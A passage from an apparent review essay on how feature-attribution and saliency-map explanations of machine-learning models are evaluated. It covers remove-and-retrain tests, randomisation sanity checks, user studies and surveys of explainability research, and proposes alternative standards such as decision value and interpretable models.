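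They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones at the top. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed features in that order without retraining the model, so a deletion test would have made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone, as it should.

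On three image datasets, removing the pixels that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Only methods that combined many noisy gradient maps in particular ways, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, clearly did better than random selection. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later included DeepSHAP in a test of this kind on small images. Removing the 70% of pixels that DeepSHAP ranked highest did not lower the new networks' accuracy.

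This result doesn't show that DeepSHAP's attributions were wrong, because the retrained network isn't the model that DeepSHAP explained. In the earlier example, the model used an income flag and ignored a postcode flag that always agreed with it, and interventional SHAP correctly gives all the credit to income. If a tester removes the income flag and retrains, the new model uses the postcode flag and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model and that duplicated information can hide a feature's importance. They reply that accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy is gone, and that testing at several levels of removal will reveal this. Such testing would reveal the drop in the flag example, but not which flag the original model used. Remove-and-retrain measures where the *data*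 contain information about the label, which is closer to what a scientist wants to know than to what a developer wants to know.

This matters a great deal in images, because neighbouring pixels are nearly duplicates. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used the model. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when scattered random pixels were removed, and 28% of the time when one random rectangle was removed. The rectangle therefore gets a much better score as an "explanation", only because its pixels are next to each other.

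Researchers may therefore be able to improve a score by blurring their maps, since a blurred map selects pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues tried this with nine kinds of map, three datasets and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant of the test meant to remove some of its biases. Many of the differences were small, and one method whose maps are already coarse did not improve consistently. Among unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in scores.

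A blur filter works only on the finished map, so it can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues conclude that a better score isn't, by itself, evidence of a more informative explanation. They are right, but blurring can make the information already in a map easier to use. If each pixel's score is right on average but noisy, averaging it with its neighbours' scores may bring it closer to the correct value. Some of the 76 improvements could therefore be real. The random rectangle is better evidence against the test because it contains no information about the model.

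### Replacing the model with a random one

A saliency map can't help to debug a network if it would look the same for any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. First, they destroyed what a network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the map after each step. Second, they trained a network to memorise images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. The network with shuffled labels matched over 95% of its training labels but could only guess on new images.

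The maps changed for plain gradients and for Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using one of the network's late layers. They hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation, as in the debugging study, or for a combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The maps from these last two methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the two methods can't support tasks such as debugging.

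Whether Integrated Gradients passed the test depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they ranked pixels by how strongly they counted for or against the class, the correlation with the original map disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But a person could still make out the bird after many more layers had been randomized, and the maps still scored as similar on measures of visual similarity. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the picture itself (minus the baseline), so the picture remains visible whatever the gradients are.

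Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test images may cause the similarity between maps. One common test set contains handwritten digits on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for an untrained network may highlight it too, since there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then match even if the method works.

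Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct map has to look different from an untrained network's map. In one task, each image showed two objects side by side, one from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for untrained networks. Both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the randomisation test to prefer one over the other.

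Their examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But if a developer's photographs each show one centred object, she still couldn't tell from the map whether the network had learned anything, so the method isn't a good choice for her. The dispute supports Yona and Greenfeld's wider suggestion to ask which method is better for a given task instead of ruling methods out altogether.

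Passing a randomisation test shows that a method's scores change when the model's weights are made random, but not that the original scores were right. A program that returned fresh random noise every time would pass, because its maps would never match. LIME and KernelSHAP should normally pass too, since they depend only on the model's outputs, which change with the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepSHAP's maps also change.

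### Overlap with a known answer

Researchers who build the data themselves know which features matter, so they can avoid both replacement values and retraining. The tests with planted tags and emojis worked this way. The usual scores measure how much of the attribution falls inside the planted region, or how closely the highlighted area matches that region.

Researchers know how they made the labels, but not necessarily how the model predicts them. They generally assume that an accurate model uses the intended features, but Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If a network solved the task using a clue the researchers had overlooked, a faithful map would highlight that clue and get a low score for it.

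Defining the right answer for a benchmark can be hard, because its builder has to decide beforehand whether attributions should describe the model or the data. In the example of the clinic that weighs patients in their clothes, a benchmark that listed only features associated with the label would leave out the weight of the clothes, so an exact account of the model would score worse. If the benchmark included that weight, methods designed to ignore suppressor variables would score worse instead.

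A map can also overlap with the right region for the wrong reason. In the watermark experiments, Clark and colleagues compared the attribution maps with the output of an edge-detection filter applied directly to the photographs. The filter also highlighted the watermark, and the maps resembled its output. Researchers who measure overlap therefore need to measure it for networks that don't use the planted feature, and for a filter that doesn't depend on the network.

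### Do more correct explanations help people predict a model?

Even if a metric measured faithfulness accurately, it would still be unclear how much a better score helps users. Baer and colleagues tested this by setting how correct each explanation was before showing it to people.

The researchers recruited 200 people in Britain and the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a series of curves and had to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. There was no actual AI. The researchers generated each curve as a random walk of 200 points, then added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B. The random walk already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants had little hope of spotting the added one unaided. A heatmap over the curve showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant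 A and a valley meant B.

The researchers varied correctness by sliding the highlight sideways. Depending on the group, it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the added peak or valley, and the rest of it fell on meaningless points alongside. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern that they thought the AI used. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

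| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Heatmap correctness clearly affected accuracy, which was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop as large as 10 points.

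They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which explanations stop helping. The results fit that interpretation, but they also fit a steady decline that levels off as accuracy nears guessing. At 70% correctness, participants were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. Either way, if a benchmark ranked the 70% heatmaps well above the 55% ones, that difference would have meant almost nothing to these users.

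Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others did no better than chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them. Even with perfectly faithful heatmaps, more than half of the participants did not reliably grasp a very simple rule. Some seem to have struggled with the format itself, because 23 people across the four groups described the highlighting but not the curve beneath it.

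Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps at 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the group did barely better than guessing. Participants who predicted accurately couldn't always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two gave none. Baer and colleagues caution that a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words.

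The experiment could isolate correctness only because it was artificial. The rule was simple, the data meant nothing to the participants, and every error was a sideways shift of one highlighted block. Real attributions may be wrong in more complicated ways, and nobody knows where LIME or SHAP would fall on this scale for a typical model. The researchers also didn't test deletion or remove-and-retrain scores, which they couldn't have set to exact levels. No group worked without a heatmap, so we can't tell from the study whether the worst heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the right place.

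Earlier studies used explanations from real methods and found a weaker connection. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Colin and others (2022) in which people studied saliency maps along with a model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new images. The experiment found no clear link between a method's faithfulness scores and how well people predicted, and on some datasets people did worse with the methods that scored higher. Kares and others compared three saliency methods on ImageNet using people's opinions of them, people's performance on test tasks, and automatic metrics. The best method depended on which kind of measure was used.

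These results are consistent with the curve experiment. The methods in the earlier studies differed in how cluttered their maps looked as well as in how faithful they were, and their scores often differed only slightly. People can also recognise what is in a photograph without a map. Together, the studies suggest that a large loss of correctness harms understanding, but that benchmark differences between published methods are a poor guide to which one will help people more.

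Forward simulation is a simplified task. Dana's loan officer can already see the model's output on her screen and needs to know whether it is right. The curve experiment didn't test this, because its imaginary AI was always right. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that success at forward simulation may not carry over to decisions people make with an AI, but they argue that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice if they can't help people predict a model in a controlled setting. This is plausible for attributions, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of highlighted punctuation would fail such a test and still improve decisions.

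## Has evaluation drifted away from what explanations are for?

A researcher can improve a method's deletion score without helping a developer, a loan officer or Dana. Critics argue that this problem is general across the field. An explanation's value depends on its purpose, they say, but most published evaluations measure something else, and nobody has shown that those measurements predict whether an explanation will serve its purpose. A method that beats its rivals in a paper may therefore be no better for anyone who uses it, and some of the field's reported progress may not be real.

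Dana's branch code is vital to the developer and useless in the letter, so it is hard to deny that an explanation's worth depends on its purpose. But a paper without a user study may still have tested its method against the right purpose. If someone only wants to know what a model computes, an explanation serves that purpose by being faithful to the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who argue most fully that evaluation has drifted, exempt research on model internals that aims at a scientific understanding of deep learning. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, make a similar exception for scientists who use explanations to discover a principle, because other experts can check the principle directly.

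### What researchers accept as evidence

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. A quantitative test appeared in 58% of the papers and a user study in 22%. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

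The 58% is less reassuring than it sounds. Nauta and colleagues sorted the measurements by twelve properties of a good explanation, and one of the two measured most often was coherence, or agreement with what people already believe (called plausibility here). The review lists about 60 papers that compared explanations with what domain knowledge suggested they should look like. If a model has learned a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation should do badly on such a test. The review lists only four papers with automated tests of whether an explanation suits its user's needs. One is the LIME paper, which included experiments with simulated users.

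Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method with people.

This is almost certainly an undercount. Suh and colleagues looked for human testing only in papers whose title or abstract contained certain phrases, such as "human experiment", "user feedback" or "end-user evaluation". The list didn't include "user study", so they could have missed papers that used that phrase instead. They say that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. But Nauta and colleagues found 22% in a narrower set of papers, so the error could be more than tenfold.

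A more informative figure from the same study is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers it found that did use one of the phrases contained no evaluation with people. Some of these papers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test, and others compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. Not all of the 128 papers that did involve people provided good evidence either. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the participant found the method explainable. If a loan officer answered yes, that wouldn't show that the method helped them approve the right loans.

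Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at more recent work. They collected 617 papers on explainability from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, published between 2023 and 2025. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed:

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The main contribution is a new method | 77% |
| Experiments show a concrete downstream benefit | 76% |
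| Experiments test faithfulness | 56% |
| There is a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| There is a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| There is a user study | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. The sample is so small that the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. They could have checked each question only about once. The model reported so few user studies that it can't have invented many, but it may have missed some. Feature attribution was the main topic of only 18% of the papers.

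The choice of conferences matters too. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 2025 papers, about 19% of those from CVPR (computer vision) and about 20% of those from ACL (language processing) reported user studies. The CVPR figure appears to be based on only 26 papers. None of the five conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge.

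In the table, 76% of papers claimed to show a practical benefit, such as finding a spurious correlation or improving a model. That is some evidence against the charge that researchers have forgotten what explanations are for. Moshkovitz and colleagues put little emphasis on the figure, and there are reasons to discount it. The language model recorded the papers' claims without judging them, and a paper could presumably be counted for finding one fault in one model. The figure also doesn't show how many researchers compared results with and without their method. Still, it suggests that weak evidence about whether explanations serve their purposes is a bigger problem than indifference to those purposes.

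The charge that evaluation has drifted is better supported on a separate question, whether the usual measurements predict how well an explanation serves its purpose. The few studies that compared faithfulness scores with people's performance found no dependable link. The scores therefore remain unvalidated, though they haven't been proven useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and call such metrics "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". That would be true of some of them, such as a retraining score that rewards a random rectangle, but researchers have tested very few of them on a real task.

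### Claims that could turn out to be false

Researchers learn nothing from a test if no result would have counted against their method. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, think this is the field's main weakness. They argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and too seldom state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, which has sometimes produced "illusory progress". They also blame the appeal of pictures, a lack of measurement and a shortage of controlled experiments with people.

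Suppose a vendor tells Dana's bank that SHAP charts help developers understand the credit model. It is hard to imagine a result that would contradict this claim. The vendor could instead predict that developers who see the charts will find the fault at branch 114 more often than developers who see only a table of default rates by branch. That prediction could turn out to be false, and it includes a baseline that the charts have to outperform.

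Leavitt and Morcos use saliency maps as a case study. Gradients tend to emphasise edges, and people find edges meaningful, so a map can look right whatever the network has learned. Leavitt and Morcos write that the methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear regardless of whether or not it was true". Yona and Greenfeld later weakened part of the evidence for this by finding that some of those methods do respond to the model when the images are chosen well. But the warning still applies to anyone who judges a map by how it looks.

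They also describe two experiments that tested whether saliency maps do what their inventors intended. In one, from 2017, people tried to predict how a network would answer questions about images, and the maps didn't improve their predictions. In the other, from 2020, the maps helped people predict a network's output on new images, but only slightly.

Falsifiability isn't enough, though, because a claim can be falsifiable and have nothing to do with anyone's purpose. For example, a researcher can test whether deleting the pixels that one method ranks highest lowers the model's output faster than deleting the pixels that a rival method ranks highest. Nauta and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos in arguing for automated metrics, which test hypotheses of this kind. Leavitt and Morcos also asked for experiments with people, but a researcher can meet their other demands with another benchmark.

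*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets out what someone repairing a model would need from a falsifiable claim: a stable cause, a predictable effect when somebody changes that cause, and clear criteria for success or failure. The paper judges that research on causes and mechanisms inside networks comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, though with serious limits of its own. Among the attribution studies, DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study comes close, because they used saliency maps only to choose what to edit in the X-rays and used the edited X-rays as the test.

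Moshkovitz and colleagues cite Casper, who led the study of planted trojans, among those who have found that post-hoc tools do little for the people they are meant to help. Engineers have two reasons to expect this. An attribution marks features of an input someone already has, so it reveals little about how the model will treat very different inputs. A developer who has the inputs can also examine them directly. If she sorts the bank's refusals and notices that the refused applicants with good records often come from branch 114, she has found the fault without attribution scores.

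Attributions should therefore have to beat plain inspection of examples, but researchers have seldom compared the two. Even the experiment in which workers improved a text classifier by deleting words had no group that worked without explanations. But with 60 features, a developer who only inspected examples might look at refusals for a long time before she thought of sorting them by branch. Attributions have also helped people find small changes to a text that made a language model fail, which they wouldn't have found by looking through a test set. That search took a lot of human effort and stayed close to the original texts.

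### Drift, or a standard that nobody met?

There is little sign that researchers ever routinely tested explanations against their purposes, so "drift", which implies that they once did and then stopped, may be the wrong word. Nauta and colleagues cite a review of 190 studies published between 1990 and 2017, of which only 21% included any evaluation beyond toy examples. In another review, from 2018, 5% of the papers evaluated their method and quantified the result. Suh and colleagues cite a quick survey of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, none of which had tested its claims with people.

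Nauta and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, and the share with user studies stayed at about 20%. Moshkovitz and colleagues later found user studies in 11% of papers, but their review covers different conferences, which could account for much of the difference. The 22% in the earlier review includes papers from CVPR and ACL, where the later figure for user studies is still about 20%.

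The field never met the standard, then, but some researchers did replace hand-picked examples with proxy metrics. That was an improvement, because metrics can reveal failures that hand-picked examples leave out. It may also have made the failure to meet the standard harder to notice. Few readers would take three attractive heatmaps as proof that a method helps anyone, but a table in which the new method scores best in every column looks like a complete evaluation.

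One comparison with the past does support the word "drift". In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use LIME to choose the better of two classifiers and to repair a bad one. Those experiments had flaws, but they addressed the purposes the paper claimed to serve, and most of the papers in these reviews contain no comparable experiments.

### What 34 users said

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked the 34 people in their survey how they had chosen and checked their methods, and whether the methods had helped. The table gives the number who chose each answer, and they could choose more than one:

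| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What were the explanations for? | Understanding patterns in data 20; enhancing trust 20; debugging and improving the model 18; complying with regulations 3 |
| Who were they for? | Machine-learning researchers and practitioners 21; experts in other fields 17; non-experts 10 |
| What kind of method was it? | Feature attribution 24; concept-based 10; counterfactual 9; an interpretable model 9; explanation by a language model 8; mechanistic interpretability 4; data attribution (tracing a prediction to training examples) 3 |
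| Why that method? | Easy to use or well documented 18; popular 16; backed by rigorous research 10; friendly interface for the end user 8 |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Against expert knowledge 15; sanity checks 13; a quantitative metric 12; a user study 4; didn't check, but they matched expectations 5; didn't check and wasn't sure 3 |
| How much did the method help? | Significantly 15; moderately 11; slightly 5; not at all 1; not applicable 2 |
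| What was difficult? | Checking the quality of explanations 15; understanding the results or explaining them to users 15; fitting the method into existing work 13; computing resources or data 10; choosing settings 9; choosing a method 8; finding ready-made software 4 |

The 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 methods between them. Only ten respondents chose a method because rigorous research supported it, so better evaluations might not change what people use unless the results also affect which methods are popular and easy to install.

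The most common check was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, the same test of plausibility that organisations described to Bhatt and colleagues in 2019. Another five people did no checks because the explanations matched what they expected.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work, but the survey had no question about this reason. Of the 34 respondents, twelve had used a metric and four had run a user study. Those who hadn't used a metric may have found metrics hard to choose or compute. Most respondents also weren't practitioners in the ordinary sense, since 24 worked at universities and six in industry.

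Of the 34 respondents, 26 said their method had helped significantly or moderately, and only one said it hadn't helped at all. Anyone who argues that evaluation has drifted away from what explanations are for has to account for this. The researchers caution that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier work found data scientists can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

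How far to believe the 26 depends on what they were doing. A developer who found a fault, fixed it and saw the model improve on new data knows that something helped, though she may not know whether she would have found the fault without the explanation. Someone who wanted to understand patterns in data or to increase trust has no such result, and could feel helped by a false pattern or by unwarranted trust in the model.

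### How much testing is it fair to ask for?

Defenders of current practice can argue that most uses of an explanation require it to be faithful, and Moshkovitz and colleagues agree. So the 56% of papers that claim to test faithfulness are working on something that most users need. But disagreement between the tests weakens this defence. A method can pass the randomisation test and do badly when testers remove features and retrain, so the claim that a method "is faithful" may depend on which test its author picked.

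There are also good reasons to begin with tests that don't involve people, and Nauta and colleagues collect several. Small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. User studies are hard to replicate and often rely on poorly paid crowd workers. Running one too early can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea before anyone has developed it. Participants may also favour simple explanations that match their expectations over accurate ones that don't. This last objection is fair for studies that ask people which explanation they prefer, but not for studies that count how many faults people find.

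Suh and colleagues reply that a pharmaceutical company would never sell a drug on the strength of laboratory results and animal trials alone. The comparison partly helps the other side, because most drug research takes place in laboratories and nobody expects every paper about a molecule to include a clinical trial. Only the drugs that reach patients need one. By that standard, the field should check whether the methods people actually use have passed a trial with users, rather than count the percentage of papers with user studies.

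LIME and SHAP have at least been tested with people, including fraud analysts and crowd workers, but in most of these trials the explanations added little or nothing to a prediction alone or a confidence score. These results make the charge that evaluation has drifted more serious. A proxy metric is a reasonable way to screen new ideas if it tends to pick out the ones that later succeed with people, and attribution researchers have few such successes to calibrate their metrics against. They can also hardly argue that the field is too young for expensive tests, since LIME appeared ten years ago.

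Another possible defence is a division of labour, in which machine-learning researchers invent methods and researchers in human-computer interaction test them. This is fine if the inventors pay attention to the results, but Suh and colleagues offer a small sign that they may not. Only 11 of their 253 papers cited the 2017 survey that had urged researchers to test explanations with people, and five of those 11 hadn't run such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want the two communities to work together, in part so that experiments with people can establish which metrics to trust.

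Deep learning advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a theory of why it worked, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that it had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see whether a network classified more test images correctly. Explanation methods would need a similar signal to advance the same way. Researchers could have one for a narrow enough task, such as the number of planted faults that developers find in an hour, but there is no general equivalent of test accuracy for explanations.

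In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar, who has written a book about SHAP, objects to the tone of such criticism. He uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for rejecting a method because nobody has perfectly defined what it measures, or because it misleads people in some scenario. People who build models for a living have to explain them somehow, and he thinks they should use an imperfect method if it does more good than harm. In his experience, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. He also points out that SHAP's scores are easy to interpret in simple cases, such as linear models.

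He is right that a counterexample doesn't condemn a method, but his evidence is less convincing. SHAP's scores are easy to verify only for models whose workings a developer could read directly, and most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often seen methods disagree.

Answering the criticism about evaluation takes evidence that a method does more good than harm, not proof that it is perfect. Molnar himself sets this condition for using a method. He considers it infeasible to establish this for explanation methods as a whole, because it would take a representative sample of all their applications and a way to measure success in each. But a bank using SHAP only needs to know whether its own developers find more faults with the scores than without them, and it could find out in a few weeks by planting some faults and giving the scores to half of the team.

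## By what standard should explanations be judged instead?

A bank that plants faults in a model and counts how many its developers find with the help of explanations has decided that the explanations are for finding faults. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the purpose of explanations equally clear in general. Some would keep feature attributions but hold them to higher standards. Others would have developers build a different kind of model or give users a different kind of help.

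### Answers to a stated question

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt and colleagues argue that a statistic of a model is useful only if it has an interpretation, meaning that it expresses an idea people already have in ordinary terms and that the connection between the number and the idea is clear. A counterfactual explanation meets this standard because it expresses what would have to change for an applicant to get a different outcome, and it clearly applies only to that applicant.

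Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but there are good ways to argue that it does. One is to show that independent attempts to formalize the idea give equivalent results, as mathematicians found in the 1930s with several different-looking definitions of a computable function. Another is to list the properties that any acceptable formula must have and prove that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP the second way, but their theorem doesn't specify the value function, so it doesn't determine a unique set of scores.

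Independent attempts to measure which features are important have diverged. LIME, SHAP and gradients give different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all express the same idea of importance. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods lack an interpretation, which is too harsh in simple cases. If Dana's bank uses a model that adds up separate effects, her −0.17 is how far her debts move the estimate compared with the average applicant's, which somebody might well want to know. But when the effect of one feature depends on the others, the score is an average over the orders in which features become known, and it is hard to think of an ordinary question that this average answers.

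Bordt and colleagues expect people to misread such scores because they already misread statistics that are much better defined. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there is no real effect. Scientists often misread it as the probability that there is no real effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests detect 80 of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the 900 false ones. Then 45 of their 125 positive findings, or 36%, are false, even though each has a p-value below 0.05. A user makes a similar mistake when she takes a score of zero for race as proof that a model is fair. Bordt and colleagues would recommend a fairness measure instead.

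They also think that no single statistic will express an idea as broad as "trust", the goal named in the LIME paper's title, and they doubt that benchmarks can supply a missing interpretation. An economist who wants to know what a typical household earns chooses the median because a few billionaires would distort the mean, not because the median beat the mean in a benchmark.

### Explanations like the ones people give

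According to Bordt and colleagues, the main rival to this view is that a model's explanation should work like a person's explanation of her own behaviour. Such explanations can convey a lot in few words. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) analyses a conversation in which Bob asks Alice why she is tanned and she answers that she was in Rome. Suppose Bob knows that either sun in Rome or a tanning salon could have caused the tan. Five combinations of trip, sunshine and salon would have left her tanned. The trip was a cause in only two of them, and it was sunny in both, so Bob also learns from her answer that Rome was sunny.

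The same answer would be poor if Bob already knew about the trip, or knew that it had rained in Rome all week. Harding and colleagues write about people, not software, but their account suggests a fair criticism of attributions. A bank's software gives Dana and the developer the same list of scores, though they know different things and need to learn different things.

However, a conversation works this well only if the listener's inferences are safe. If a loan officer tells Dana that she was refused because of her debts, she will naturally infer that somewhat lower debts would have helped. But if the model has a cutoff at 35%, getting down to 36% wouldn't help. So an attribution put into friendly words invites conclusions that the scores don't support. The bank should adapt its letter to Dana, but only after running the model to establish the facts. Bordt and colleagues think that scores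 such as SHAP's will mainly help people trained in data science.

### Explanations worth what they add to a decision

A statistic can have a perfectly clear meaning and still be no use to anyone. Guo and colleagues therefore value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if it doesn't, and sending the patient home without one is worth, say, 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of patients have the disease:

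| What the doctor knows | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 30% have the disease | No biopsies | 0.50 |
| Exactly who has the disease | Biopsy those patients only | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 |

However much the patients' features reveal, knowing them can't raise the payoff above 0.65, and neither can an explanation computed from them. Guo and colleagues' proof implies that the explanation would add nothing for a doctor who already made perfect use of the features and the prediction, because it wouldn't change her estimate of the disease or, therefore, her best choice.

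No real doctor knows how every possible X-ray relates to the disease, so an explanation can help her. But it can only make up for some failure to use the information already available, and the size of that failure limits how much it can help.

Guo and colleagues turn this into three values. The numbers in this example are invented, and assume that the features identify the disease perfectly.

- **Theoretic value** is the most that anyone could gain from the features. Here it is 0.65 − 0.50, or 0.15.
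- **Human-complementary value** is what remains to be gained beyond the information in people's own decisions. Suppose doctors biopsy 40 of every 100 patients and find the disease in 24. Their average payoff is 0.54, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better, so 0.11 remains.
- **Behavioural value** is the change when people actually receive the explanation. If the doctors then find the disease in 27 of 40 biopsies, their payoff rises to 0.57, a gain of 0.03.

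If a study reported only the 0.03, readers wouldn't know whether the result was disappointing. Compared with a possible 0.11, it is a modest success with plenty of room for improvement.

The researchers applied the first two measures to a model trained on hospital records and chest X-rays. The features had a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline payoff. They also calculated how much an ideal reasoner would gain from an explanation without the features. LIME and SHAP were worth less than showing the most similar patient with the same prediction, or the most similar patient with a different one. All four explanations were worth far less than the features.

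These results are weak evidence about real doctors. The researchers inferred the "human" decisions by applying rules to radiology reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that those decisions contained very little useful information. The researchers also had to group similar X-rays to estimate the values. They warn that an explanation with little value by itself might still help people more in practice, by leading them to make better use of the features.

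Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments is more revealing. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from LIME's choice of words. In the other, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, nearly all the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues say the experimenters could have discovered this before the experiment by testing people without explanations.

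This standard suits anyone whose success can be measured. For debugging, the payoff is the repaired model's accuracy on new data, as in the experiment where workers deleted misleading words. When people disagree about the payoffs, Guo and colleagues propose calculating the values over a range of them. But the standard doesn't capture everything the bank owes Dana. Suppose the bank's letter blames only her debts and conceals the role of her branch code, and she pays the debts down and gets the loan. The letter improves her decision, but she never learns that the bank treated her unfairly.

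### Pursuing the ends directly

The philosopher Krishnan (2020) questions whether interpretability should be a general goal. According to Chen and colleagues' summary in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Krishnan argues that the concept is unclear and of doubtful use, and that researchers should concentrate on the ends it is meant to serve, since interpretability is only one possible way to achieve them. If the bank wants to avoid discrimination, it can compare approval rates and error rates between groups. If it wants a model that will still work next year, it can test the model on recent applicants.

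In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similarly practical view of models used in medicine. He argues that their opacity is a problem insofar as it might stop them from working in new settings or stop clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. On this view, a hospital has to check for those two failures but doesn't have to make every model understandable.

But somebody has to think of a direct test before it can be run. The bank knows to compare approval rates by sex, but it may not suspect branch 114. In the COVID-19 study, tests at other hospitals showed that the model was faulty, while saliency maps drew attention to the side markers and shoulders. Explanations can also be valuable in themselves. Dana may want to know the true reason for her refusal even if it changes nothing.

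Chen and colleagues accept much of Krishnan's criticism but would keep attribution methods as narrow diagnostic tools. A doctor uses an X-ray to look for a fracture and a heart monitor to look for an irregular rhythm, and neither gives her a general understanding of the patient. Likewise, they want researchers and users to agree on one specific problem, check that simpler diagnostics don't solve it, and only then test an explanation method on it. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires evidence that attributions help with each problem, and for most problems nobody has yet provided it.

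### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes using interpretable models, which don't need post-hoc explanations. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

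If the model at Dana's bank were a short table of points, anyone who read it would see that applicants at branch 114 lose points, and a developer could ask why. The bank could copy the reasons for a refusal straight from the table and work out what score Dana would need.

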